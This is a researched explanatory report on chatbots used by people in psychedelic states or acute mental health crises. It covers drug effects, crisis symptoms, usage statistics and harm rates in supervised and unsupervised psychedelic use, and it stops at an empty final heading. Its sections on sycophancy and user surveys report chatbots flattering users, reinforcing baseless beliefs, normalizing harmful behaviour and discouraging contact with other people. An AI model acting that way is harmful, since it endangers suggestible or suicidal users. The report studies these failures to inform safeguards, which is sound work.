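# Safeguards for chatbots used by people in crisis or in altered states

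## What are altered states and crises, and why would a chatbot matter in them?

An altered state is a temporary, marked change in perception, thought and sense of self. The psychedelics psilocybin and LSD, and the related drugs MDMA and ketamine, bring one on within an hour. An acute crisis is a period of suicidal thinking, mania, psychosis or panic in which a person may come to harm within hours or days. People now talk to chatbots during these episodes, or afterwards to work out what happened. Safeguards are the measures companies, clinicians and lawmakers take to keep those conversations from causing harm. Psychedelic therapy, in which a patient takes a psychedelic under supervision, is a useful comparison because its practitioners have long had to look after people whose judgement is temporarily unreliable.

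### What the drugs do

The US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) sorts these drugs by how they act in the brain. Psilocybin, which occurs in certain mushrooms, and LSD, which is synthetic, work mainly through one type of receptor for the chemical messenger serotonin. MDMA, often sold as ecstasy, makes the brain release serotonin and also raises the activity of dopamine and norepinephrine. Ketamine blocks a receptor for glutamate, another chemical messenger. NIDA classes it as a dissociative drug because it tends to make people feel cut off from their body and surroundings.

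Two trials at the University Hospital in Basel give the clearest comparison of the first three. Holze, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *Direct comparison of the acute effects of lysergic acid diethylamide and psilocybin*, gave 28 healthy volunteers LSD, psilocybin and a placebo on separate days, and neither volunteers nor staff knew which was which. Both drugs altered the sense of time and weakened the felt boundary between self and world, which researchers call ego dissolution. At comparable strengths, the two drugs differed in almost nothing except how long they lasted. Arikci, Borgulya and colleagues (2026), in *Acute dose-dependent effects of 4-bromo-2,5-dimethoxyphenethylamine (2C-B)*, compared that synthetic drug with MDMA and psilocybin in a similar trial of 24 people. MDMA brought bliss, a sense of unity and a feeling of insight, with much weaker visual effects than psilocybin. Only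 psilocybin raised anxiety above the placebo level, and one volunteer left the study after a difficult session on it. MDMA and psilocybin both made people feel more trusting, more open and closer to others. Psilocybin also increased two wishes that seem to conflict, to be with other people and to be alone. A chatbot suits both wishes because it offers conversation with nobody else in the room.

Patients given ketamine for depression have described hands that "felt backwards" and floating in an empty void, according to *Patients’ Voices on Ketamine for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a review of interview studies. Some felt calm and light, and others panicked when the detachment went further than they had expected. Siddiqi's guide for clinicians, *Harm Reduction and Safety in Recreational Psychedelic Use*, also lists confusion, abrupt mood changes and memory trouble that can outlast the drug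 by hours or days. The dissociation is short. It peaks 30 to 40 minutes after a nasal dose, according to *Intranasal Ketamine for Depression in Adults*, and *Efficacy and safety of ketamine for post‐traumatic stress disorder* gives about two hours after an infusion.

| Drug | Average length of effects | Shortest and longest in the trials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 5.6 to 6.5 hours | 2.5 to 12 hours | Holze and colleagues; Arikci and colleagues |
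| LSD | 9.3 to 11 hours | 5.4 to 20 hours | Holze and colleagues |
| MDMA | 4.8 hours | 2.1 to 7.3 hours | Arikci and colleagues |
| Ketamine | 1.5 to 2 hours | no figure | *Intranasal Ketamine for Depression in Adults* |

The variation in how long a drug's effects last matters as much as the average. Someone who takes LSD at noon will probably be back to normal by late evening, but could still feel it the next morning.

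Judgement suffers along with perception. NIDA warns that people on these drugs may behave in unusual and dangerous ways, particularly when nobody is there to step in. The sense of meaning changes too. *Psychedelic Harm Reduction and Integration* describes psychedelics as "non-specific amplifiers" that intensify whatever is already in the mind and make it seem larger and more significant. *A rapid narrative review of the clinical evolution of psychedelic treatment* lists increased suggestibility among the effects. Avram, Rogg and colleagues (2021) discuss one theory of why this happens in *Bridging the Gap?*. According to this theory, the brain constantly weighs what it expects against what the senses report, and psychedelics relax its most general expectations, so that sensations and ideas it would normally discount get through. A rival model places the change lower down, in the thalamus,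 a relay station that filters signals on their way to the cortex. Avram and colleagues think the imaging evidence fits both.

None of this makes the resulting insights false, but the "insightfulness" score in the Basel trials doesn't measure whether they were right. Volunteers rated their own experience on a questionnaire once the drug had largely or wholly worn off, so the score measures how strongly they felt they had understood something.

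### Set, setting and supervised therapy

The same drug can bring joy or terror, and much of the difference comes from what practitioners call set and setting. *Psychedelic Therapies for Comorbid Major Depressive Disorder and Chronic Pain* explains that set is the person's state of mind beforehand, including expectations, mood and history, and setting is the place and the company. Outside clinics, the usual precaution is a trip sitter, a sober person who watches over someone taking a psychedelic. Psychedelic therapy builds similar care into three stages. In preparation, the patient learns what may happen, practises ways of staying steady, settles on a purpose and arranges support for afterwards. These steps roughly match the four parts of preparedness in McAlpine, Jaglinska and colleagues (2026), *Digital Intervention for Psychedelic Preparation (DIPP)*, the plan for a trial of an online preparation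 course. During the session, the patient takes the drug and a trained monitor (called a "facilitator" in Oregon and Colorado) stays until the effects have passed. In integration, over the following days or weeks, the person makes sense of the experience, usually with help, and decides what, if anything, to change because of it.

Few people get this treatment. Most psychedelic use, NIDA notes, takes place outside medical and research settings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved esketamine, a close relative of ketamine, for severe depression that other treatments have not helped. It rejected an application for MDMA-assisted therapy in 2024, as *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy for Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa* recounts. Psilocybin is closer. Compass Pathways announced on November 9, 2026 that it had completed its application, Kuntz (2026) reported in *NDA Submission Complete*.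 Later that month Compass and a second developer, Usona, were still competing for the first approval, according to Parrish (2026), in *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*

### Suicidal crisis, mania and psychosis

The DSM, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, has no entry for a suicidal crisis. Galynker, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*. They are advocating for their own proposal, but their criteria work as a description whether or not the DSM adopts them. The main criterion is a frantic need to escape a situation that feels unbearable and inescapable. The person also has emotional pain or extreme anxiety, circling thoughts that will not stop, agitation or sleeplessness, and withdrawal from other people, which can include evasiveness with those closest to them.

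A suicidal crisis can develop very quickly. Galynker and colleagues cite evidence that suicidal thoughts may first appear as little as 15 minutes before an attempt. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, a study of psychotherapy outpatients, also describes crises that precede an act by only hours or minutes. Asking about intent is of limited help. Galynker and colleagues report that up to 75% of people who die by suicide denied any intent at their last meeting with a health professional.

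Mania is a period of unusually high or irritable mood and energy. *Bipolar Disorder*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, lists symptoms such as racing thoughts, fast talk, little need for sleep and a feeling of being unusually important, talented or powerful. In bipolar I disorder, a manic episode lasts at least seven days or is severe enough to need hospital care sooner. In hypomania, the milder form, the person may feel productive and think nothing is wrong, while family and friends notice a problem.

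Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. NIMH's *Understanding Psychosis* lists its two typical signs as delusions (false beliefs, such as that people on television are sending the person special messages) and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not). Psychosis can accompany schizophrenia, severe depression or mania, and sleep deprivation or drugs can also cause it.

A psychedelic state can look a lot like the start of psychosis. Healthy volunteers on psychedelics may show disordered thought, paranoid thinking and a disturbed sense of self, and *Psychedelics action and schizophrenia* likens their loss of control over their thoughts to an acute schizophrenic episode. Avram and colleagues describe how the two differ. Hallucinations on psychedelics are mostly visual, whereas people with psychosis more often hear things. The drug state ends within hours. People on a psychedelic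 also usually know that the drug is the cause, while people in a psychotic episode take what they experience as real. But someone who no longer realizes they have taken a drug will look, from outside, much like someone who is psychotic.

The evidence on ketamine is mixed. The review of ketamine for post-traumatic stress found dissociation but no psychotic or manic states, while NIDA warns that the drug can cause short episodes of psychosis and worsen symptoms in people with schizophrenia. Trial patients received measured doses under supervision, which may explain much of the disagreement.

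MDMA resembles mania most closely, with effects that include euphoria, energy and sociability. Unlike mania, these effects fade by the end of the day. A frightening psychedelic experience involves the same extreme anxiety as a suicidal crisis, and sometimes the same sense of unreality, but the drug wears off, whereas a suicidal person feels trapped in their life as a whole. The thinking may also differ, since Galynker and colleagues describe suicidal thinking as locked into one negative pattern, nearly the opposite of the loosening that the relaxed-expectations theory attributes to psychedelics. These states can overlap, as when a person takes LSD while manic or suicidal.

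Duration is the most practical way to tell a drug state from an illness, but a single message contains almost no information about how long the state has lasted. Someone who writes at two in the morning that everything is connected and sleep no longer matters could have taken LSD four hours earlier or been manic for four days.

### How chatbots work, and which kinds there are

Siddiqi cites a survey of people who had a hard time on psilocybin. A quarter had taken it alone, and only 2.7% had a trusted, sober guide with experience of such sessions. A chatbot is available at any hour, and *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users who fear its judgement less may share unusual beliefs with it more readily. These are the main reasons to take chatbots seriously here, and the rest concern how they produce their answers.

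A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and writes each reply by predicting, piece by piece, a likely continuation of the conversation so far. If a user says the radio is sending them private messages, that belief becomes part of the model's input, and so does any reply that accepts it. Olisaeloka and colleagues stress that the replies can seem caring or authoritative without any basis in real comprehension or verified fact. Whether models understand anything is disputed, but either way, a reply's fluency and warmth are no sign that anyone has checked its content.

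Companies then train the model further on people's preferences. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare replies, and the company builds a second model to predict which ones they will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. People tend to like being agreed with, so this training partly rewards agreement. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful situations. Developers also train against sycophancy, so that figure may not apply to later models. A sober user may receive undeserved praise for a business plan. A person on psilocybin is more suggestible and trusting than usual,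 and some clinicians suspect that agreeable replies can reinforce a delusion.

A chatbot also has very little information, usually only what the user types or says, and it may have no record of how much time passed between two messages. In the trial by Arikci and colleagues, staff measured blood pressure, heart rate and temperature at least hourly for nine hours. Holze and colleagues kept an investigator in the next room for up to a day. A chatbot cannot take a pulse or notice that the user has stopped making sense to the people nearby, and if the user stops typing, it cannot tell whether they are asleep or in an emergency.

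Some products add memory, either by saving notes about the user or by searching earlier chats, and include the results in the new conversation. An earlier mention of bipolar disorder might then make the chatbot more cautious when a user sounds elated and says they haven't slept. But memory can also bring a grand theory from an earlier chat into a new one as though it were settled. Many companies also run classifiers, separate programs that score messages for signs of danger such as talk of self-harm. A high score may block a reply, bring up a crisis line's number or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Classifiers typically work from the same text as the chatbot, so they also miss what the text doesn't show.

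Products differ in purpose as well. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is for any task, and its makers did not design it as a treatment. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, acts as a friend, partner or character over a long period, which gives its maker a commercial interest in the user's attachment. A user or an outside developer can also give a general-purpose model a custom persona by writing standing instructions that set its name, manner and role, such as trip sitter or spirit guide. The company that trained the model may never have tested it in that role.

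A clinical product is one that its maker offers as a treatment or part of one, which can bring it under medical device rules. Research tools can be far narrower. McAlpine and colleagues' trial plan includes a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram that asks volunteers for voice notes of about a minute, with a few set questions, during the ten days before and after their psilocybin session and at intervals over the following nine months. The chatbot collects data on their thoughts and moods, while people supervise them on the day of the session.

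## Who uses chatbots this way, and what do they report?

People use chatbots as trip sitters while a drug is working, for support during a crisis, and to make sense of the experience afterwards. Crisis use is the only one that companies and researchers have tried to count, and their counts are rough. Most of what is known about the other two uses comes from app makers and a few people who spoke to journalists.

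### During a trip

In 2023 Peter, then a master's student in Alberta, Canada, took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms at home with ChatGPT as his trip sitter. He had recently lost his job and his cat had died, he told MIT Technology Review for a 2025 article. Early on he panicked and typed that he had taken too much. ChatGPT replied that the effects were temporary and suggested deep breaths, a change of room and a playlist it had made for him beforehand. The panic faded. Peter sent the chatbot dozens of messages over about five hours, nearly as long as psilocybin's effects lasted on average in the Basel trials.

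Trey, a first responder from Atlanta with a long history of heavy drinking, gave WIRED a similar account in 2025. He took a very large dose of LSD and used an app called Alterd as his sitter. Alterd is an AI journal for people who use psychedelics or cannabis, or who meditate, and its chatbot draws on the user's entries. Trey said he no longer craved alcohol afterward.

It is hard to know how much the chatbots helped. Peter's panic might have passed without the chatbot, as such panic often does, and the drug and Trey's own wish to stay sober could explain his change as well as the app could. Both men were also willing to tell a reporter about an illegal act, which is easier when the story ends well. Someone who ended up in an emergency department, or who remembers little of the night, has less reason to come forward. The two accounts show that people use chatbots this way and that it can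 go smoothly, but not how often it does.

A few developers have built chatbots for this purpose. The makers of TripSitAI present it as a harm reduction tool for difficult moments during a trip and for integration later. The Shaman is a custom persona that runs on ChatGPT and plays a wise old Native American spiritual guide. AURA comes from Unlimited Sciences, an organization that studies psychedelic use. Its *How AURA Differs From ChatGPT for Psychedelic Questions* describes AURA as an education and support tool covering safety, preparation and integration, built from real users' questions. These descriptions come from the makers and don't include how many people use the chatbots in the middle of a trip.

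Nobody appears to have measured how common AI trip sitting is. There may be many potential users, since the survey Siddiqi cites suggests that taking psilocybin alone is not unusual.

### Counting people in crisis

The best-known estimates of crisis use come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced changes to the model behind ChatGPT. The company wrote guides to recognizing signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis, mania or unhealthy attachment in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and estimated how often such signs appeared in real conversations. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two results into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the same calculation gives the third.

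| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding them up would count some people twice.

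OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the total. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users are psychotic or manic, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. Among a million users, it would flag 700 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the company would report 0.17% when the true figure was 0.07%. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but the announcement gives no error rate.

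The count can also be too low. The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint at their plans or tell the chatbot nothing. It also covers only one week, so the total over a year must be higher. Nobody outside the company can say by how much, because some of the same people presumably return week after week.

None of this shows that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since any service with 800 million weekly users will have many suicidal people among them. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) cites a figure of 12.8 million US adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023, or about one in twenty. OpenAI's numbers probably include some people on drugs too. A person on LSD who writes that strangers are broadcasting their thoughts could easily count as a possible case of psychosis, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for intoxicated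 users.

OpenAI's later figures cover time spent on ChatGPT. In October 2026 the company said that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% of them talk to it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A low average does not rule out a small number of very long and distressing conversations. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) still cited the 0.15% estimate in November 2026, which suggests that OpenAI had not replaced it.

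Anthropic counts conversations instead of users, and its categories are much broader than crisis. In a 2025 study, it classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as "affective", meaning that people came for emotional support, advice or companionship. It put companionship and roleplay together at less than 0.5%. Anthropic later sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% of them sought personal guidance, and 27% of those concerned health and wellness, according to *Anthropic Analyzed 1M Claude Chats*. These health and wellness conversations made up about 1.6% of the sample and presumably included many questions about sleep and diet. The two studies used different categories, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% does not indicate growth. Google does not appear to have published a comparable estimate for Gemini.

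*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gathers several population surveys, which cover people regardless of which chatbot they use. In one, 24% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for mental health. An estimated 8% of adults in Britain use AI for emotional purposes in a given week. Among US teenagers, 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support in one survey, while 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship in another. Wording probably explains much of that gap, since a teenager who chats with an invented character for fun may count as seeking companionship but not support. Use is more common among people who are already unwell. Ajmani and colleagues cite a survey in which 49% of Americans with mental health concerns had turned to chatbots for psychological support.

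Emotional use is common, at least in the United States and Britain, but the surveys don't show how much of it happens during an acute crisis. People also use the word "crisis" loosely. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used AI in what they considered a mental health crisis, and only four described active suicidal thinking at the time. The most common triggers were trouble with another person (40%), a worsening of an existing condition (28%) and feeling overwhelmed by life (25%).

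### What people in distress say about it

Of those 53 people, 42 were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the experience they described, which was their most memorable one of turning to AI in a crisis. Two-thirds had used ChatGPT. A significant number said they did something constructive afterwards, such as talking to a friend. But the researchers recruited them through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a US charity, for a survey about AI use in a crisis. People who had tried a chatbot once and found it useless may well have ignored the invitation.

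Varadarajan and colleagues provide the most detailed picture. They first read Reddit posts by people who had used AI while in distress, then turned the recurring themes into questions for a survey of 202 US adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had also had recent mental health problems. Just over half had thought about suicide in that year, some of them only as a wish not to wake up, and a tenth had spent time in a psychiatric hospital. The sample can't be used to estimate how common such use is, because it included only users, but it is much more informative about what happens to people who are seriously unwell.

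Three-quarters of respondents found the conversations helpful or a relief often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful or destabilizing that often. People whose chatbot had helped them organize their thoughts tended to report better outcomes. Ninety-eight people answered a question about whether they had held off from acting on suicidal or self-harm urges, and among them, help with organizing thoughts was the chatbot behaviour most closely linked to holding off. The link was moderate (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match), and it could run in either direction, since someone calm enough to organize their thoughts may already be in less danger.

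Chatbots did less well at helping people stay safe from such urges, the task with the highest stakes. Of the 107 people who rated this goal as very or extremely important, 61% said AI helped with it often or almost every time. Of all the goals in the survey, it had the widest gap between how much people cared about it and how often they got help.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54% of people had also seen a chatbot do at least one of these dangerous things: encourage or normalize a harmful behaviour, discourage the user from talking to other people, or reinforce a belief that had no basis. The share was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts and 67% among those with them. Of the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital that year, 19 had seen such behaviour. People who used chatbots more often were no more likely to report it, so heavy use doesn't explain the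 pattern. Sicker people may write things that draw worse replies, or they may judge and remember the replies differently. The survey relied on memory, so it can't separate these explanations.

People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as everyone else, but also more harmful behaviour by the chatbot, more reliance on it and more bad experiences. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a person can find a chatbot comforting most nights and still get a dangerous reply once.

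Users also gave mixed reports in a smaller interview study by Siddals and colleagues, which Varadarajan and colleagues review. They described emotionally meaningful support and preferred the flexible conversation to the scripted replies of older mental health apps, but complained about the chatbots' poor memory and limited guidance.

Surveys and interviews can't reach users who have died, so collections of users' accounts leave out their experiences. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot that she had hidden from her therapist, parents and best friend. Her mother had noticed that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but this seemed natural for someone looking for a job. If Rottenberg had filled in a satisfaction survey a month before her death,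 she might have rated ChatGPT well. Her case alone can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Making sense of a trip afterwards

The evidence on integration comes mostly from the features apps offer and a few users' accounts. Alterd lets people question a chatbot that answers from their own journal. Trey also used it this way, asking how his trips had made him wiser. The question assumes that they had, and a model trained to please is unlikely to challenge that assumption. TripSitAI and AURA both list integration among their purposes. There are also scattered individual cases, such as a London patient who used ChatGPT to work through a psychedelic experience.

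No survey of psychedelic users seems to have asked how many of them use chatbots this way. The closest data come from Varadarajan and colleagues, whose participants were distressed but had not necessarily taken any drug. In that group, 61% said they often or very often used AI to make sense of a particular event, memory or thought, and 57% said they used it that often to get through a moment of intense distress. If people who have taken psychedelics are similar, integration could be a more common use than trip sitting. It is also easier, because the user can do it sober, at any time in the following weeks, without having planned anything before taking the drug.

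### Why a chatbot and not a person

Cost is the obvious reason to use a chatbot instead of a professional. A supervised psilocybin session in Oregon costs about $1,500 to $3,200, while a basic version of ChatGPT is free. Outside places with legal programmes, such as Oregon and Colorado, finding a professional trip sitter can be "next to impossible", according to GreenState's *AI is guiding psychedelic trips*. In ordinary mental health care, 31% of the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues said they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford professional help, and 29% because they couldn't get it soon enough.

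Yet cost and access were the main reason for only 19% of them, while for 49% the main reason involved other people. The most common answer, which 62% chose, was that they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so at least a fifth of the whole group had someone to turn to but held back to avoid burdening or worrying anyone. Also, 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

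Ajmani and colleagues heard much the same from a poorer group. About a third wrote that they had no professional or friend available at the time, and another third that they feared being judged. These shares are lower than in the later survey partly because people had to come up with their own reasons, which takes more thought than ticking them on a list. Sometimes the problem was with the person they would normally have called. One participant had just fallen out with a boyfriend who was their only support.

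Some of the people without anyone to talk to had a regular therapist but couldn't reach them at that time of night. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. The US crisis line 988 is free and always open, but more than half of the 53 had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would usually turn to one. People on psychedelics can also call the Fireside Project, a free support line staffed by people, which has had many callers. One person said they chose ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort", which is a real advantage for someone who is exhausted or frightened, or who can no longer follow a phone menu.

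Other people avoid professionals because they think they don't need one. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 28% had thought their problem was not serious enough. They may often be right, but people in the early stages of mania also tend to think their problem isn't serious.

Fear of consequences is the motive crisis users share most closely with drug users. A fifth of the people in that survey were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that nobody would look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if she were admitted to hospital. Someone who has taken an illegal drug may fear the police, losing their job or a note in their medical record. A chatbot can seem safer because no person is listening, but the company usually keeps a record of the conversation, which a friend in the room would not.

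## How often do psychedelic experiences cause harm, with and without professional care?

Serious harm is uncommon in modern clinical trials of psychedelics. Most of it appears after the day of the session, in people who were already ill. No comparable rate exists for unsupervised use, so nobody can say exactly how much harm screening and supervision prevent.

### What happens in trials

*Adverse Events in Studies of Classic Psychedelics* (Hinkle, Graziosi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest count. The review found 214 studies in which researchers gave people LSD, psilocybin or the related drugs DMT and 5-MeO-DMT. Of these, 114 had usable safety data, covering 3,504 participants. No healthy volunteer had a serious adverse event, which in trials broadly means one that threatens life, puts someone in hospital or leaves a lasting disability, whether or not the drug caused it. About 4% of participants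 with an existing psychiatric or neurological disorder had such an event. These events included worsening depression, suicidal behaviour, psychosis and seizures.

Among participants with a psychiatric disorder, most serious events happened after the monitor had gone home, which matters for anyone designing safeguards. *Adverse Events and Psychedelics* (Hinkle, Choi and Yaden, 2026), by two of the same researchers and a colleague, reports that 0.3% of these participants (about 3 in 1,000) had a serious event within 48 hours of taking the drug. By the end of the longer follow-up, the figure was 4% (about 40 in 1,000).

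The drugs may not have caused all of that 4%, because people with severe depression sometimes become suicidal or enter hospital without taking anything. A comparison group helps to show how much of the harm comes from the drugs, and the largest comes from Compass Pathways' two late-stage trials of psilocybin for depression that other treatments had not relieved. In COMP005, 171 people took a single full dose and 87 took a placebo. In COMP006, 581 people took two doses three weeks apart, at full, medium or very low strength. *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Derman, 2026) reports that over 26 weeks of COMP006, 5.7% of the full-dose group (about 17 of 296 people) had a serious adverse event, against 6.3% of the very-low-dose group (about 9 of 143). In COMP005 the figure was 5% at six weeks.

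The full-dose group in COMP006 did not have clearly more serious events than the very-low-dose group, which is reassuring evidence that psilocybin did not cause most of them. But with so few events, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The very-low-dose group may also have done worse than untreated patients would, because people who can tell they got the weak dose may be bitterly disappointed. Kéri (2026), in *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, raises this problem for psychedelic trials in general and notes that by July 2026 Compass had released only summary results, so outsiders could not check how it had handled missing data.

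Suicide is the outcome that worries clinicians most. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* describes an earlier Compass trial of 233 people in which three participants showed suicidal behaviour, all of them in the full-dose group. The later trials did not repeat that pattern. Fewer than 1% of participants reported suicidal thoughts as an adverse event, and the one case of suicidal behaviour in COMP006 was in the very-low-dose group. The same review pooled seven randomized trials and found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly more with psilocybin than in the comparison groups. But Kéri cites an analysis of individual participants in which the average improved while a few people got much worse.

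Milder adverse events are common, with or without psilocybin. In an English trial, *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*, researchers recorded 164 non-serious adverse events among the 30 people in the psilocybin group (about five and a half per person) and 123 among the 30 in the placebo group (about four per person).

### How far to trust a clean record

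In modern trials, Hinkle, Graziosi and colleagues found no suicides, no lasting psychosis and no hallucinogen persisting perception disorder (HPPD), in which visual disturbances continue long after the drug has worn off and cause distress or interfere with daily life. Rare cases are still possible. If researchers see none among 3,504 people, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,200, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people). The record is also incomplete. Of 68 studies published since 2005, only 16 described a systematic way of looking for adverse events, and only 20 reported all adverse events instead of just those the researchers attributed to the drug.

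Newer trials have reported serious problems among participants. Kéri describes the EPISODE depression trial, in which one participant developed HPPD and more people had suicidal thoughts on the day of a full dose than in the other groups. In another psilocybin trial, two people had severe, persistent anxiety that needed medical attention. In an LSD trial, three participants were hospitalized with worsening depression between 24 and 102 days after a dose, though two of them were in the low-dose group and the investigators thought LSD an unlikely cause. A fourth person, also from the low-dose group, died by suicide seven months after leaving the study, and the trial did not record the death as a serious adverse event. According to Psychedelics Today's *Psychedelic Policy Briefing* (2026), Helus Pharma reported in November 2026 three serious events that it attributed to treatment in a trial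 of a modified form of psilocin, the substance the body makes from psilocybin.

None of these cases suggests that serious harm is frequent, but they show that the reported rate depends on how long researchers follow participants and what they count as harm.

### Legal services in Oregon and Colorado

Clients of the legal psilocybin services in Oregon and Colorado take the drug with a licensed facilitator, but unlike trial patients, they don't need a diagnosis and aren't selected to suit a study. Oregon has required its service centres to report adverse reactions since 2025, the year Colorado's first centres opened. Reports like these are good at capturing what staff see, such as a panic that ends in an emergency call. They capture the late events that dominate the trial figures much less reliably, because a client who becomes suicidal three weeks after a session may never tell the centre.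 The incident counts therefore aren't directly comparable with the 4% from trials.

Kéri thinks compulsory registers could provide the missing evidence if they followed clients for long enough and recorded the same information each time, and warns that without them, wider access would generate "volume without reliable evidence". The closest thing so far to a follow-up of ordinary patients comes from Switzerland, where doctors treated 115 people with LSD or psilocybin under a compassionate-use scheme, which allows unapproved drugs for patients with few other options. Kéri reports few serious complications over one to three months, but the study had no control group and relied on routine clinical notes.

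### What happens without supervision

In the best-known study of bad trips, a 2016 online survey, Carbonaro and colleagues asked 1,993 people about their single most difficult experience on psilocybin mushrooms. Eleven per cent said they had put themselves or someone else at risk of physical harm, and 2.7% had received medical help. Among those whose bad trip had happened more than a year earlier, 7.6% had sought treatment for persistent psychological symptoms. Three people described what looked like the start of a lasting psychosis, and three had attempted suicide. Yet 84% of respondents said they had benefited from the experience.

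A higher dose, a longer trip, physical discomfort and a lack of social support were all associated with greater difficulty. These associations may offer some support for supervision, but the survey asked each person about only one extreme event. Someone with fifty easy trips and one terrible one reported only the terrible one, so the 7.6% doesn't measure how often an ordinary trip leads to treatment.

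Two studies from Ontario, Canada, examined people who needed hospital care for hallucinogen use. Myran and colleagues (2024) used health records to follow about 9.2 million residents with no history of schizophrenia or a related disorder. Between 2008 and 2021, 5,217 of them visited an emergency department because of hallucinogen use. After adjusting only for age and sex, the researchers found that these people were about 21 times as likely as the general population to be diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder within three years. Adjusting for other drug use and earlier mental illness as well reduced the figure to 3.5 times, so those factors accounted for most of the original difference. Hallucinogens may not have caused all of the remaining difference, because people in the earliest, undiagnosed stage of psychosis may be more likely to take drugs or to react badly to them. In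 a second study, Myran and colleagues (2025) found that people who had needed hospital care for hallucinogen use were about 2.6 times as likely as similar members of the general population to die within five years, though again hallucinogens may not have caused all of the difference.

Other studies have followed or surveyed users whether or not they had a bad experience. Kéri describes a study that questioned people four weeks after they had taken a psychedelic. Almost a third (32.1%) had noticed at least one visual after-effect, such as more intense colours or afterimages, but fewer than 1% found it distressing. In a large survey of users, 13% reported at least one harm. Large US population surveys have generally found no more psychological distress or suicidality among people who have ever taken a classic psychedelic than among those who haven't. These surveys make widespread, severe psychiatric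 damage unlikely, but they could easily miss serious harm in a small, vulnerable group. Healthier people may also be more willing to try the drugs.

### Why the numbers can't be subtracted

The difference between the reported rates of harm with and without supervision doesn't measure the benefit of professional care.

| Source | Who was counted | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinkle, Graziosi and colleagues | Trial participants with an existing disorder | Serious adverse events from any cause | About 4% |
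| Derman | COMP006 patients on the full dose | Serious adverse events from any cause, over 26 weeks | 5.7% (6.3% on the very low dose) |
| Carbonaro and colleagues | People recalling their worst trip, over a year later | Treatment sought for lasting symptoms | 7.6% |
| Kéri, on a follow-up study | People who took a psychedelic outside a trial | Distressing visual after-effects at four weeks | Under 1% |
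| Kéri, on a large survey | Psychedelic users | At least one harm | 13% |
| Myran and colleagues | People who needed emergency care | New diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder within three years | 3.5 times the general population, after adjustment |

Every row has a different denominator, the group that the harmed people are a share of. The Ontario records, for example, include everyone who came to an emergency department but not everyone who took a hallucinogen. The 5,217 patients would be about 5% of users if 100,000 residents had taken one over those years, but only about 0.5% if a million had.

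Selection distorts the comparison in both directions. Trials exclude people with a personal or family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder, which makes the drugs look safer than they would be for everyone who might take them. But participants in depression trials are often very ill. In COMP006, their current episode had lasted more than three years on average. A healthy student who takes mushrooms at a party may have a lower risk of a serious event in the next six months than a supervised trial patient, simply because the student was well to begin with. Surveys also attract people who have a striking experience to report.

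The drug also differs. A trial participant takes a known amount of a pure substance, while someone at home may have misjudged the amount, mixed it with alcohol or bought a different substance. Kéri concludes that the two kinds of research estimate different things, so a low rate of harm in trials doesn't show that frequent unsupervised use is safe, and harm after an unknown mixture of drugs isn't evidence against taking two measured doses in a clinic.

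### Has anyone tested the safeguards themselves?

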